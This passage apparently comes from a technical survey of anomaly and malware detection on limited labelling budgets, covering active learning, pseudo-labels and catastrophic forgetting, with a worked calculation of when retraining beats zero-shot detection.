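*SEED* (2026), a study of malware detection on a limited labelling budget, puts an analyst's capacity at about 80 samples a day. At a million inputs a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms, enough work for more than twelve analysts. Sethi and Kantardzic's framework recovered from simulated attacks with labels for less than 6% of inputs on average, but at a million inputs a day, 6% is 60,000 labels.

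The usual response is active learning, in which a program chooses the most informative samples for experts to label and then retrains the detector. *Trident* (2026) calls it the predominant technique against drift in malware detection, effective but costly and slow. *ADAPT* (2025) cites savings of up to eightfold in labelling costs. The selection rule also affects the results. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* reports detection 17 percentage points higher than with uncertainty sampling, which selects the inputs the classifier labels with the least confidence. Uncertainty sampling would never select the anomalies around −4 in the one-dimensional example, because the classifier labels them normal with high confidence.

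Labelling inputs at random avoids this bias but finds rare anomalies slowly. If a new anomaly makes up one in 10,000 inputs, an analyst who checks 80 random inputs a day will find one about every 125 days. Showing that a detector misses few anomalies takes even longer. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 accepted inputs is an anomaly, the analyst would have to check about 30,000 of them without finding any, which would take more than a year at that rate.

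Until expert labels arrive, ADAPT uses pseudo-labels, which are the detector's own confident predictions treated as correct. In Hossain and colleagues' audit, pseudo-labels raised OUTPOST's AUROC by 0.038 to 0.065 on the three small graphs with relabelled classes. They did not help on any graph with real fraud, and on two of those graphs OUTPOST did better without them. The gains were measured at the best test epoch, and about half of the benefit disappeared under the validation rule. Pseudo-labels cannot correct a mistake that the detector makes confidently, and training on that mistake may reinforce it.

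Another approach makes more use of old labels. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies AdvDA, a detector that aligns older labelled programs with newer programs, few of which are labelled.

Retraining can also cause errors. SEED warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new malware makes a detector worse at recognising older families, some of which return. New examples can also cause false alarms, as they did in Akhi's prompt filter. An operator should therefore keep old examples in the training set and recalibrate the threshold on recent normal data after every update.

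### Retraining or zero-shot generalisation?

A simple calculation shows when retraining is worth the wait. Suppose a new kind of anomaly arrives r times a day for H days. The detector catches a share R₀ of them at first and a share R₁ after retraining on day T. Then:

Missed anomalies = r × [T × (1 − R₀) + (H − T) × (1 − R₁)]

If ten anomalies occur each day for 100 days, a detector that catches 60% of them without any training examples, and never retrains, misses 400. A detector that catches 20% at first but 95% after two weeks, once it has retrained, misses 155. If the attack lasts just two weeks, the first detector misses 56 and the second misses 112. Retraining is therefore more useful against anomalies that persist or recur, while zero-shot generalisation matters more for brief attacks.

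The delay T depends on R₀, because analysts usually learn about a new anomaly when the detector flags one, but the calculation treats the two as independent. At ten anomalies a day, a detector that catches 20% of them flags its first after about half a day on average. A detector that catches 0.1% takes about 100 days, and an analyst must still recognise that alarm among the false ones. Unless a victim or another organisation reports the anomaly first, a detector with almost no zero-shot generalisation may never get the examples it needs for retraining.
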